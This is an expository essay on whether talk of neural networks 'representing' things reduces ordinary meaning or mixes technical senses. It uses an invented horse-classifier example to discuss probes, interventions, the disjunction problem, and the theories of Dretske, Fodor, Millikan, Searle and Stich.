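# What it means to say that a neural network represents something: ordinary meaning reduced, or a mix of scientific uses

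## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Researchers often explain what brains and artificial neural networks do by saying what their internal states represent. For example, a neuroscientist might write that cells in a rat's brain encode the animal's position, or a machine-learning researcher that a language model represents the sentiment of a review. These verbs come from ordinary talk about minds and language, in which a thought is about something, a sentence means something, and either can be true or false. The everyday notions behind such talk are called folk semantics. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how the research vocabulary relates to folk semantics. Some hold that scientists are discovering what it really is for one thing to be about another. Others think "represents" has become one or more technical terms, whose conditions of use vary with the aims of the research.

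Suppose a researcher is studying an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs by what they show. The researcher finds a pattern of activity inside it (technically, a direction in its activations) that is strong when a photograph shows a horse and weak when it shows a car, a person or a cow in daylight. The pattern is also strong for a few photographs of cows at night. The researcher reports that the network represents horses.

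The measurements so far equally support the plainer claim that the pattern responds to horses. The word "represents" adds at least the possibility of a mistake. If the pattern represents horses, its response to some cows at night is a mistake, which it would not be if the pattern merely responded to both animals. The word also suggests that later stages of the network use the pattern as a stand-in for horses when producing an answer. Whether either addition is justified depends on what the researcher measured.

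### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. In the classifier, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last layer produces a score for each label, such as "horse". Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores are nearly right on a large set of examples. Nobody chooses what the units in the middle layers respond to, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that looks for the mechanisms inside trained networks.

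The activations of one layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a list of the same length. To find how far an activation vector **a** reaches along a direction **v**, we multiply the matching entries and add the products: **v·a** = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … . Suppose a layer has only three units and the horse direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A horse photograph that produces the activations (2, 0, 1) scores 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. A photograph of a cow in daylight produces (0.1, 1.5, 0.2) and scores 0.2. The photograph of the cow at night produces (1.5, 0.4, 1) and scores 1.8. These numbers are invented, and real layers often have thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same.

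*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains directions through the example of furriness. It says that when a layer's activation vector reaches far along the "furriness" direction, the model at that layer is representing the input as strongly involving furriness. The dispute here is over whether a large number justifies the phrase "representing the input as". The same paper adds that being a horse, unlike being furry, doesn't come in degrees, so the score for a direction like the horse one is better read as something like strength of evidence than as how much of a horse is present.

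Researchers have two main ways of testing such a direction. One is to train a probe, a small model that reads a property off another network's activations. Given the activations for a few thousand photographs labelled "horse" or "no horse", the probe finds the direction that best separates the two groups. A good result shows that the activations contain enough information to tell whether a horse was in the picture, but it does not show whether the network's later layers use that information. To test that, researchers use the second method, intervention, in which they change the activations mid-run and record what happens to the output. If removing the horse component from the activations for a horse photograph makes the "horse" score fall sharply, and adding it to the activations for a photograph of an empty field raises the score, then the direction causally affects the answer.

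*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes both tests in its definition of a feature. It defines a feature for a given concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of that concept. Researchers have found a single direction that steers language models towards or away from refusing requests, but the review warns that this does not show that the direction is a model's only or complete representation of refusal.

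### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

The phrase "the horse representation" can refer to either of two things that philosophers distinguish, the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical item that carries the content, here the direction in activation space. The content is what the state is about, here horses, or perhaps "there is a horse here". On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the territory is part of the content. The vehicle and the content have quite different properties. For example, the direction has one entry for each unit in the layer, which is not a property of horses.

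Interpretability researchers mostly talk of "features". In the post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Williams (2024) showed that single papers use the word both for parts of a network and for the things those parts respond to. In an influential 2020 paper on circuits in vision networks, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. They also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. By contrast, the features in a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues are mostly things to which a neuron responds, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but occasionally they are directions or neurons.

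Researchers still use "feature" in different senses, even though the ambiguity has been pointed out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts features in activation space, whereas *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". Usage varies even when the word refers to something inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that interpretability researchers apply it to individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

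The ambiguity causes a problem in the case of the cow at night. The horse feature is present in the vehicle sense, since the direction scores 1.8, but absent in the content sense, because the photograph shows a cow. One would want to call this mismatch an error, but we can't describe it if we use the same word for both senses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the distinction separates two lines of research. Researchers can ask what a model represents, such as horses or only large dark four-legged outlines. They can also ask how the model represents it, whether with single neurons or with directions, and in which layer.

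One reader of Williams's post doubted that this was the worst confusion. The reader thought it was harder to keep straight the difference between features that researchers find by their local statistics and features that they find by their effect on the whole computation. That difference is close to the one between what a probe detects and what an intervention detects, and it is independent of the distinction between vehicle and content.

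"Representation" also has a loose use in machine learning, where it can mean any intermediate pattern of activation. Williams and colleagues note this use, but suspect that people chose the word because they assumed the patterns carry usable information about something. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares the concept of representation across philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, uses the neutral term "internal state" when it is still unclear whether a state represents anything.

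### Misrepresentation and the disjunction problem

Smoke means fire, and spots of a certain kind mean measles. If there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning and notes that it cannot be false. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles", however, keeps its meaning when Colleen is well, and so do thoughts. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, held that a system must have "the capacity to get things wrong" to have anything close to meaning when it gets things right. So if the horse direction is to represent horses in a sense that resembles the everyday one, it must be able to misrepresent, which requires a false content and not just an unusual cause.

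It is hard to say what would make the content false. The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, tests this on a case much like the present one. Someone who has a mental symbol that means *horse* meets a "deceptively horsey looking cow" and takes it for a horse. Because the cow caused the symbol, the proposal implies that the symbol's meaning must include cows of that sort. What looked like a false application of "horse" is then a true application of "cow or horse".

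Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave this argument, now known as the disjunction problem, its standard form. Suppose that a state R represents whatever it correlates with best. Let R be the direction, and suppose that of every thousand photographs that make it strong, 970 show horses and 30 show cows at night. We would like to count the 30 cow cases, "wild" in Fodor's term, as errors. But "horse" fits 97 per cent of the cases, and "horse or cow at night" fits all of them. The disjunction correlates better, so on this proposal R represents the disjunction and the 30 cases are not errors. Cummins, in the chapter *Covariance II* of *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), draws the general lesson that on the simple causal view an alleged misrepresentation can always be removed by redescribing the content. Objecting that the route from cows to the state is unreliable does not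 help, because the route becomes as reliable as one likes once the circumstances are described in enough detail (this breed, this angle, this little light).

Someone who has trained a classifier will probably answer that the training settles what the state represents, since only horses were labeled "horse". Dretske argued much the same about learning in general. He held that the correlations set up during a learning period fix the content, so later departures from them count as mistakes. Fodor objected that this ignores what would have happened if a cow at night had turned up during training. It would have set off the state too, so the state already represented horses or cows at night. One can reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner. Fodor granted that this would distinguish the cases, but then the teacher's intentions fix the content, so content has not been explained without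 presupposing it.

Fodor's point applies to a network trained on human labels. If the direction is about horses because the people who wrote the labels meant horses, then it gets its meaning the way a stop sign does, from people who already mean things. That may be good enough for engineering, but it would not show that the network has contents of its own. The same explanation also doesn't work for a network that learned without labels.

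Two related difficulties apply to networks almost unchanged. The encyclopedia article points out that microelectrodes might trigger someone's "dog" state when no dog is present, yet no one would want to include electrodes in the meaning of "dog". A researcher does much the same to a network by adding the horse direction to its activations for an image of an empty field. The article also raises the question of why a state should be about the dog rather than the dog's image on the retina, which causes the state just as reliably. Similarly, a classifier receives only arrays of pixel values, so one can ask why the direction should be about horses rather than a certain kind of array.

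*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the problem directly to network activations, using an example with different animals in which a horse in poor light triggers the activation that supposedly represents dogs. The title of another 2026 paper, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, suggests that interpretability researchers also meet the problem in practice. The right response depends on what the network's state represents. If it represents coffee and activates on coffins by mistake, the network has to be improved to distinguish the two, but if it represents some odd category that includes both, the network is making no error and the researcher's label is wrong.

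We can't tell which of these diagnoses is correct from a probe or an intervention alone. A probe trained on "horse or cow at night" would do slightly better than one trained on "horse", but pushing the activations along the direction raises the score for "horse" whichever diagnosis is correct. Philosophers have tried to exclude the unwanted causes by appealing to normal conditions, to functions that come from natural selection or learning, and to dependencies among causal laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these attempts is generally accepted, and a recurring complaint is that they tacitly assume the meaning they are supposed to explain.

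### How a scientific term can stand to an ordinary one

Even an agreed solution would not settle how the researcher's "represents" relates to the everyday "about". There are more options than the usual two, "it really means something" and "it is only a metaphor".

The two might be the same concept. The task would then be analysis, which means stating the conditions under which ordinary speakers count a thought or word as being about horses, and checking whether the direction meets them. Or science might discover what aboutness is, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O by studying water, unconstrained by what people had in mind when they used the word. Stich, in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992), quotes the philosopher William Lycan, who expected a similar discovery about belief. Lycan held that the ordinary word "points dimly toward a natural kind" that only a mature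 psychology will reveal, and that much of what common sense holds about beliefs could be wrong while we would still be talking about beliefs. A theoretical identification like this usually comes with a reductive account, which says in non-semantic terms (cause, information, function, selection) what having a given content consists in.

Explication is less ambitious. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose, and it does not matter much if the two differ on borderline cases. Cummins's procedure, as Stich reports it, was to find out how a particular scientific theory uses representation to explain things, and then to ask what representation has to be for those explanations to work. An interpretability researcher who stipulates that "represents horses" shall mean "a probe can read horses off it, and changing it changes the answer" has explicated the term.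 Ordinary people would not talk that way, but this is no objection to the definition. If its purpose was to find errors, however, it is an objection that the definition does not distinguish "horse" from "horse or cow at night".

An eliminativist holds that the everyday notion of representation refers to nothing, just as "phlogiston" referred to nothing, and that a mature science will do without it. A deflationist accepts that the inner states are real causes of behaviour but holds that investigators assign their content for their own purposes. On this view, the horse direction exists and affects the output, but "horse" is the researcher's description of it, and its response to the cow at night is an error only relative to the job the researcher takes the network to be doing.

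The last possibility is that "represents" is a hybrid term, combining ordinary aboutness with technical conditions in a mix that depends on the research aim. A group that wants to catch misclassified animals might require that the state can be wrong about what is in front of the camera, and care little which layer carries it. Another group, studying how information moves through the layers, might require only that a probe can identify the animal from the state and that later layers depend on that information. Both would write "represents horses", but each would keep a different part of the ordinary notion. This is partly a claim about how scientists use words, so evidence about usage is relevant to it in a way that it isn't to a proposed identification.

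Stich found that telling identification apart from elimination requires a theory of reference. Suppose cognitive science ends up with inner states that have some of the properties common sense gives to beliefs but lack others. If a word refers to whatever fits the description people associate with it, then on a strict version of that view nothing fits, and beliefs do not exist. If a word refers to whatever its use traces back to causally, then beliefs exist and people were wrong about them, but by the same reasoning phlogiston exists too and is the stuff now called oxygen. Stich first looked for a theory between these two, but came to think this was a mistake, because many intermediate theories are possible and nothing singles out one as correct. The same findings about neural networks may therefore support either the claim that ordinary meaning is real or the claim that it is an illusion,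 depending on an assumption about how words refer.

### Stich's question and O'Brien's reply

The argument about reference is part of Stich's larger complaint that philosophers had produced many theories of mental representation but had said very little about what such a theory was for. He found that the phrase "theory of mental representation" covered several projects, which fall into two families.

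Theories in one family aim to describe a commonsense concept. People easily say that a friend believes it will rain, and they mostly agree with each other about such claims, so they presumably rely on tacit knowledge. A theory succeeds if it describes that knowledge accurately. Stich thought philosophers were wrong to pursue this by proposing definitions and hunting for counterexamples, a method that assumes the concept has necessary and sufficient conditions. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her co-workers had given reasons to doubt that concepts in general have such conditions. People sort things partly by their similarity to typical cases, and they count emus as birds although emus neither fly nor sing. Stich went further and said that no commonsense concept studied so far had turned out to be definable. He also conceded that nobody had yet systematically studied concepts like *believing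 that p*, so extending his claim to them was an extrapolation.

The other family treats mental representation as a natural phenomenon. Stich compares it to disease. Anthropologists can find out how various cultures conceive of disease, but someone who wants to know what disease is should study medicine. Similarly, a theory of representation describes the notion that the best cognitive science uses, and repairs it if necessary. Everyday judgments do not count against the theory. Stich expected several correct theories, since different branches of cognitive science may use different notions. The notion that Cummins extracted from computational psychology ignores a system's history and surroundings, so it gives the same contents to any two systems with the same physical make-up. Cummins argued that everyday attributions of belief do depend on both. A second classifier could have exactly the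 same weights as the first but be put together by accident and never trained. On the computational notion, its horse direction represents whatever the original's does. Someone using the everyday concept may well hesitate to say so, but if Stich is right, that hesitation is evidence only about the everyday concept.

Stich also denied that a scientific notion needs a reductive definition to be respectable. Phoneticians have no physical definition of the sound /p/, and primatologists have none of grooming, but trained observers agree on which cases count, and Stich thought that was enough. This is a good defence where such agreement exists, but someone would first have to show that it exists for the contents of network states. Researchers can agree that the direction scores 1.8 on the cow at night and still disagree about whether the state is false of the cow or true of a wider category.

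Stich's harshest conclusion, which also drew the most attention, was that most people in the field had no coherent project that their methods could carry out. O'Brien (1993), in *A Conflation of Folk Psychologies*, replied that Stich had failed to see what these people were doing. "Folk psychology" usually refers to the everyday practice of making sense of people through their beliefs and desires. It can mean either the theory of mind implicit in that practice or the mental mechanism that enables people to make judgements about beliefs and desires. O'Brien argued that Stich had confused the two, and that the argument for his harsh conclusion fails once they are distinguished. O'Brien claimed only that Stich had not shown the conclusion to be true, not that it was false.

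A psychologist may find that people add by using rules of thumb and remembered examples, but this doesn't mean that someone who asks what numbers are is doing bad psychology. Roughly the same is true of a philosopher who takes from everyday practice the idea that some states are about things, and asks what facts about the world could explain this. The philosopher needs no view on how an ordinary speaker's brain sorts beliefs from desires. Rosch's findings would be evidence about that sorting. They would still count against anyone who bases a definition only on intuitions about cases, so O'Brien's reply defends some of Stich's targets better than others.

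Stich himself soon drew a very similar distinction. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, separate two senses of "folk psychology". In the internal sense, it is the body of information in people's heads that they use to predict and explain each other. In the external sense, it is the set of commonplaces that people readily accept, or a theory that systematises them. One of their commonplaces is that a person who watches a traffic light turn green usually comes to believe that it has turned green. They compare folk psychology in the external sense to a grammar that a linguist writes to capture speakers' judgements, without claiming that the same rules are in anyone's head. Several grammars may fit the judgements equally well, and several theories of belief and aboutness, with different core concepts, may fit the commonplaces equally well. Anyone who claims to have explained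 what people ordinarily mean by "about" then has to say which of these theories the explanation is for.

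## The reductive view: science explains what ordinary talk of meaning is about

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor tried to say which parts of common sense a science of the mind would have to preserve. It would need inner states that are true or false (or, in the case of desires, satisfied or frustrated), that cause behaviour and one another, and that mostly obey the generalisations people already rely on. For example, other things being equal, someone who wants an outcome and believes that only one step will bring it about tends to take that step. Fodor stipulated these conditions, and admitted not knowing how much of common sense has to be true for there to be beliefs at all. But he thought that such a psychology was possible and already partly in place. If so, science can explain what ordinary talk of meaning is about without replacing that talk.

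### Why everyday psychology might be true

The argument begins with how well everyday psychology works. A stranger in Arizona telephones Fodor in New York and invites him to lecture the next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and names a 3 p.m. flight, and some days later the two meet at the airport. Anyone who overheard the call could have predicted the meeting by inferring the men's intentions from their words and their behaviour from those intentions, though nobody could have predicted it from the physics of their bodies.

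Critics answer that such predictions have exceptions. People do what they say they will do unless they were lying or talking in their sleep, and if the exceptions never end, the generalisation may be empty. Fodor replied that geology has such exceptions too. A meandering river erodes its outer bank unless it freezes or somebody builds a dam, and the claim is not empty even though "dam" is not a term of geology. His reply seems right that everyday psychology is no worse off than most sciences, but it doesn't show that the states everyday psychology mentions are real.

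Fodor thinks these inner states are real because trains of thought resemble arguments. Sherlock Holmes notices a ventilator, a dummy bell-rope and a bed clamped to the floor, and suspects a snake. His account to Watson gives both the causes of his suspicion and the grounds for it. In a simpler case, someone who comes to believe that there is a horse in the field usually comes to believe that there is an animal in the field, and the second belief must be true if the first is. This match between what causes a belief and what supports it would be a remarkable accident unless the same inner states had both the contents and the causal powers.

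Ryder (2009) gives a related reason in *Problems of representation I*. A person who can judge that the sun is bright can also hope, fear or pretend that it is. We would expect this if the person had a single representation meaning "the sun is bright" that could combine with each attitude, and it would be surprising if the attitudes had no part in common. In Fodor's representational theory of mind, to believe that there is a horse here is to have a mental symbol that means "there is a horse here" and plays the causal role typical of beliefs. To hope so is to have the same symbol in a different role, and thinking is a causal sequence of such symbols.

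Critics can most easily resist the argument at this step. Ryder reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributions of belief are true when they fit a pattern in behaviour. On this view, a Labrador that fetches its leash when it hears "Walkies!" believes it is about to go out, even if a different brain state produces the behaviour each time. Dennett also described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no symbol in the program meant this. Fodor answered that a science has to match common sense only in the central cases, just as chemistry identifies water with H₂O although the water in rivers is impure. That is fair, but how many cases are central is then an empirical question, and some philosophers argue that neural networks have no separate belief states at all.

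Fodor next used computers to show how one state could have both content and causal powers. A computer responds only to the physical form of its symbols, their syntax. Given the symbols "P" and "if P then Q", it can write "Q". If "P" means that it is raining and "Q" means that I need to drive to work, the computer has derived a true conclusion from true premises, although nothing in it responded to rain. Fodor held that a symbol's form determines what the symbol does, much as a key's shape determines which locks it will open.

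We still need to explain what makes "P" mean that it is raining. Fodor wanted a statement of the form "R represents S if C", where the condition C contains no words like "means", "true" or "about". If such a condition exists, everyday explanations that appeal to beliefs and desires can be literally true in a purely physical world.

Fodor wrote that the loss of belief and desire might be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Stich and Ravenscroft illustrate the point with Lincoln, who may have signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he believed it was good strategy. If there are no desires or beliefs, both explanations are false. But Stich and Ravenscroft also remark that explicit arguments from "a mature science will not mention beliefs" to "beliefs do not exist" are hard to find. So the failure of Fodor's project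 would not by itself cause the catastrophe.

### Symbols as the counterparts of beliefs

The philosopher William Ramsey uses the name "Standard Interpretation" for a common reading of theories that treat thinking as the manipulation of language-like symbols by rules. As he describes it in *Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the symbols are the scientific counterparts of beliefs, desires and concepts, and theorists call them representations for that reason. Few authors state this view outright, but Ramsey finds it implicit in much of the literature. Part of its appeal is that computation gives beliefs a place in science, and our familiarity with beliefs makes it natural to treat symbol manipulation as thought.

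The horse direction does not fit this picture well. Later layers use it by multiplying and adding, the network need not contain a rule like "if horse, then animal", and the direction does not have separate versions for believing and hoping. But Fodor's remaining problem still applies, since we want to know what makes the direction about horses rather than about anything that is either a horse or a cow at night. Three well-known reductive accounts offer answers.

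### Dretske's answer: information

In *Covariance II* and the chapters that follow it, Cummins summarizes Dretske's 1981 account in two claims. First, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given the state, is exactly 1. Second, the state's content is the piece of information it carries that is not nested in any other. A state that guaranteed the presence of a horse would also guarantee the presence of an animal, but the information about the animal is nested in the information about the horse, so the content would be *horse*.

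In the invented figures used earlier, when the direction is strong, the probability of a horse is only 0.97, while the probability of either a horse or a cow at night is 1. The direction therefore doesn't carry the information that there is a horse, and "horse" cannot be its content.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), reports one of Dretske's reasons for not lowering the required probability to, say, 0.9. Suppose that, given the state, "it is a horse" and "it is brown" each have a probability of 0.91. The probability that both are true can then be as low as 0.91 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.82. The state would carry the information that the thing is a horse and the information that it is brown, but not the information that it is a brown horse.

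But if the required probability stays at 1, a state with the content p can never occur when p is false, so error is impossible. Dretske first tried to solve this by counting only the correlations during learning. Cummins adds two objections to the one from Fodor described earlier. Organisms seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, and the account leaves out innate representations. The first objection also applies to classifiers, which usually still make some mistakes when their training ends.

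Dretske later proposed that a state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so when the tank is full of water, the gauge misrepresents it as full of fuel. Stich summarises how learning could create such a function. An inner state indicates F, and conditioning makes it cause a movement *because* it indicates F. Indicating F is then its function. If training connected the direction to the label "horse" because the direction indicated horses, then it fails to perform its function when it responds to the cow at night.

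But it isn't obvious which function a state has. Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets and cannot live where there is oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them down, away from the oxygen-rich surface. A bacterium moved there from the southern hemisphere swims up and dies. We could say that its magnets misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water, or equally well that they correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field and the bacterium was unlucky.

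Dretske thought that a more complex system would settle the matter. Suppose an inner state responds both to the magnets and to a temperature sensor, and can learn to respond to new cues. Then no single cue correlates with the state throughout its history, but oxygen-free water does. By the same reasoning, a direction that responds only to photographs might represent no more than a kind of pixel array, while one that also responds to the word "horse" and to recordings of neighing would more plausibly represent horses. Cummins objects that the appeal to function adds nothing here, because correlation alone determines what the state represents. The reasoning also favours *horse* only over *array of pixels*. It gives no reason to prefer *horse* to *horse or cow at night* unless we already know that under ideal conditions the state would respond only to horses.

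### Fodor's answer: asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own account does without a learning history. It looks for the cause on which the other causes depend. For the horse direction it requires two things to be true:

1. If horses did not make the direction strong, cows at night would not either.
2. If cows at night did not make the direction strong, horses still would.

It is plausible that cows at night trigger the response only because they look like horses, and that a network with better training could stop responding to them while still responding to horses. The response to cows then depends on the response to horses, but not the other way round, so the content is *horse* and the response to a cow is an error.

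Cummins doubts that any single way of reading the two statements makes both of them true. Suppose that a horse, or a cow at night, produces a horsey outline in an early layer, and that the outline makes the direction strong. If we stop horses from affecting the direction by cutting the link between outline and direction, cows lose their effect too, as statement 1 requires. But if we use the same cut to stop the cows, horses also lose their effect, and statement 2 is false. We could instead cut the link between animal and outline, for instance by covering every horse with a bulky blanket. Cows at night would still produce the outline, so statement 1 would be false. To make both statements true, Fodor has to use the first kind of cut for statement 1 and the second for statement 2. Cummins concedes that Fodor may stipulate this, but finds it hard to believe that the state means *horse* because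 of something so contrived. The point matters for networks because a researcher can actually make either cut and will get different results.

Another of Cummins's examples suggests that the account puts things in the wrong order. A tribe's children learn to catch mice, which the tribe needs for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. They learned to respond to shrews only because the tribe needs mice, and they can respond to mice only because they practised on shrews. Neither connection is more basic, yet the children's idea is of a mouse, and they are wrong when they apply it to a shrew. Fodor replied that only a person's present dispositions count, however the person acquired them.

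Interventions on a network raise a simpler difficulty. A researcher could make the horse direction strong by adding it to the activations, even if horses had never made it strong. Since this cause does not depend on horses, the account seems to give the direction the content *horse or tampering*. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* argues that the condition is also too easy to meet, since some dependencies of this form have nothing to do with meaning.

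The horses that the network misses are also a problem. If only the horses that set off the direction counted, its content might shrink to *horse seen from the side*. To avoid this, Fodor needs conditions under which any horse would set it off. For a human thinker, these include paying attention and drawing the right inferences, which themselves involve content. Fodor held that a mechanism reliably linking horses to the symbol is enough, provided we can pick it out without using semantic words. Cummins compares this to explaining caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove, which identifies caloric but does not explain it. Fodor's answer works better for a classifier, because its mechanism is a list of weights that anyone can inspect. Even so, we can use the weights only to predict which photographs will set off the direction, not to determine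 which of those responses are errors.

### Millikan's answer: selected function

Ruth Millikan's account of representation starts from what the users of a state need. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping by earlier hearts explains why hearts exist now. Hearts also make noise, but that isn't their function, because it doesn't explain why they exist. Millikan's main example of content is the dance a bee uses to direct other bees to flowers. The other bees fly in the direction that corresponds to the dance's orientation. This response has survived because there were flowers in that direction often enough, even if not usually. So the dance means that there are flowers there, and it is false if there are none.

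The bees' success also requires that no predators are waiting on the way, so why doesn't the dance mean *no predators in that direction*? Cummins explains Millikan's answer with the law for the period of a pendulum, T = 2π√(l/g), where l is the length and g the strength of gravity. The law leaves out friction, which we can add afterwards as a correction. We can't start with friction and add length as a correction, because there is no such thing as how a pendulum would swing if length played no part. Flowers are like length, since the value of the bees' response depends directly on them, whereas the absence of predators is a background condition.

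The philosopher David Papineau gives a similar account of monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. On his account, each call is true when the behaviour it prompts would help the monkeys survive, so the first is true when there is a leopard, the second when there is an eagle, and the third when there is a snake.

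On this account, the users of the classifier's direction are the later layers, which give "horse" a high score when the direction is strong. During training, this reduced the network's error when the photograph was of a horse and raised it when the photograph was of something else. The cases where it reduced error explain why the weights that produce and use the direction have the values they do. So the direction has the function of being strong for horses, and its response to the cow at night is a mistake, whether such mistakes make up 3 or 60 per cent of cases.

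Millikan's account handles error better than Dretske's and Fodor's do, but some doubts remain. Each photograph that contributed to the successes also showed a *horse or cow at night*, since every horse fits that description. A follower of Millikan has to say that being a horse explains the success and that fitting the longer description merely accompanies it, as the heart's noise accompanies its pumping. That is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which explanation is best. Strictly speaking, training also rewarded agreement with the labels, so if the labellers consistently took mules for horses, the direction acquired the function of responding to mules as well, whatever the labellers meant by "horse".

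Egan raised a more general doubt in a comment on the philosophy blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*. Egan held that neither informational nor functional accounts yield contents as fine-grained and determinate as people assume. Whatever relation a mental state has to cows, it also has to "cow stages", the brief slices that make up a cow's life. The difference doesn't matter for debugging a classifier, but it does matter to the claim that science has explained ordinary meaning, because ordinary thoughts are about cows, not cow stages.

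### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to go on writing philosophy. Many people would say Swampman believes that the house is up ahead. On Millikan's account Swampman has no beliefs, because nothing in its head has a history of selection. Dretske's account, which appeals to learning, gives the same result. On Fodor's account Swampman does have beliefs, because it has all of Davidson's present dispositions.

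The classifier mentioned earlier, whose weights are identical to the trained network's by accident, is the neural network equivalent of Swampman. On Millikan's account it represents nothing, so it makes no mistake when it labels the cow "horse". An ordinary copy of the trained network's file can represent things and make mistakes on this account, because it has its weights as a result of the original's success.

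*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* considers a compromise drawn from the philosopher Joe Levine, that Swampman might lack the concept of water but still have a concept of watery substances. The accidental classifier would then represent horsey-looking things. The paper rejects this suggestion, arguing that Levine's conclusion does not follow.

Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, not an analysis of the everyday concept. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) makes this point about function, the notion on which her theory of content rests. Imagining water made of something else does not refute a chemist who says that water is H₂O. Millikan likewise wants to describe the phenomenon that underlies the cases in which we speak of purposes and normally explains why they resemble each other. Swampman resembles those cases but lacks the underlying phenomenon, much as fool's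 gold looks like gold but is a different substance.

This reply keeps intuitions about Swampman from refuting the theory, but it doesn't yet show that the theory describes what ordinary speakers are talking about. Every thinker anyone has met had both a history and present dispositions, so speakers have never had to choose which of the two "about" refers to. The claim that it always referred to the historical relation depends on an assumption about how words refer, and Stich found that philosophers had no agreed way to settle such assumptions.

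### Searle: symbols have no meaning of their own

John Searle denied that computation could be thought. In his example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in a language he understands. When questions in Chinese come in, he matches shapes according to the rules and sends out sensible answers in Chinese. Ramsey separates two conclusions that Searle drew. The first is that running a program is not enough for understanding. The second, which bears directly on Fodor's argument, is that the symbols in a computer don't represent anything and have only the meanings that people assign to them. Similarly, a classifier's sums would come out the same if the same pixel values came from dental X-rays.

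A popular response is the robot reply, on which symbols acquire meaning of their own once they have the right causal connections to the world. Searle denied that such connections are enough. Ramsey sets that dispute aside and points out that if meaning comes from the connections, then the computational theory by itself contains no representations, only items that could become representations with the help of a further theory. Fodor can accept this, because computation explains how states with contents could cause one another in a sensible order, and the theory of content explains how they get those contents.

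Ramsey thinks a theory might describe both what a symbol causes and what connects it to horses without explaining how the system uses it *as* a representation of horses. Similarly, someone might know what a quarter does inside a vending machine, and how it came to be worth 25 cents, without knowing that people exchange it for goods. Millikan's account seems less open to this complaint than Dretske's or Fodor's, because it starts with a user. Ramsey's remedy is to stop requiring computational symbols to resemble beliefs.

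### Stich: everyday content is too vague for science

Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* accepted that one could read computational symbols as beliefs, but argued that scientists should not. Stich held that we ascribe beliefs to others based on their similarity to ourselves. To say that a toddler believes there is a horse in the field is roughly to say that the toddler is in a state like the one that would lead the speaker to say "there is a horse in the field". If the toddler doesn't know that horses are animals, a parent may still find the state similar enough, while a zoologist may not. Marras (2022), in *Stephen Stich's From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, summarises the objection as being that belief ascriptions are incurably vague and relative to context and observer. Ramsey notes that the practice also fails for people very unlike the speaker, such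 as small children and people with severe mental illness.

Stich added that content depends partly on a person's relations to the outside world, so sorting inner states by content gives different groups from sorting them by causal powers. Stich therefore recommended a psychology that sorts inner states only by their syntax. In one of Stich's examples, Mary inhales smoke and runs out of a burning building. The usual explanation is that she believed there was a fire and wanted to escape. Stich's explanation mentions only inner strings of symbols with certain forms, which cause other strings and finally the running. Stich did not have to deny that people have beliefs in the everyday sense. Ryder notes that Stich left room for them in common sense, which also includes tables and chairs, though no scientific theory mentions those.

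Fodor replied that Stich had missed the distinction between a science's laws and the mechanisms that sustain them. The two usually need different vocabularies, so psychology can have laws about beliefs while the mechanisms behind those laws respond only to syntax. The philosopher Ned Block objected that if we should drop content because syntax gives a finer-grained account, we should drop syntax too, because chemistry is finer still. Ramsey thinks this objection fails because Stich was comparing two ways of sorting the same symbols at one level, not recommending a lower level of description.

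Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, argued that without content we can't see thinking as rational. Ramsey answers with a dilemma. If "rational" means only that the processes follow the rules of logic, Stich's syntactic theory can account for that, since the rules of logic are about form. If it means that people act on beliefs and desires, the argument is that we must treat the symbols as beliefs in order to treat them as beliefs. To answer Stich, one would have to show that sorting states by content allows worthwhile explanations or predictions that the syntactic theory misses.

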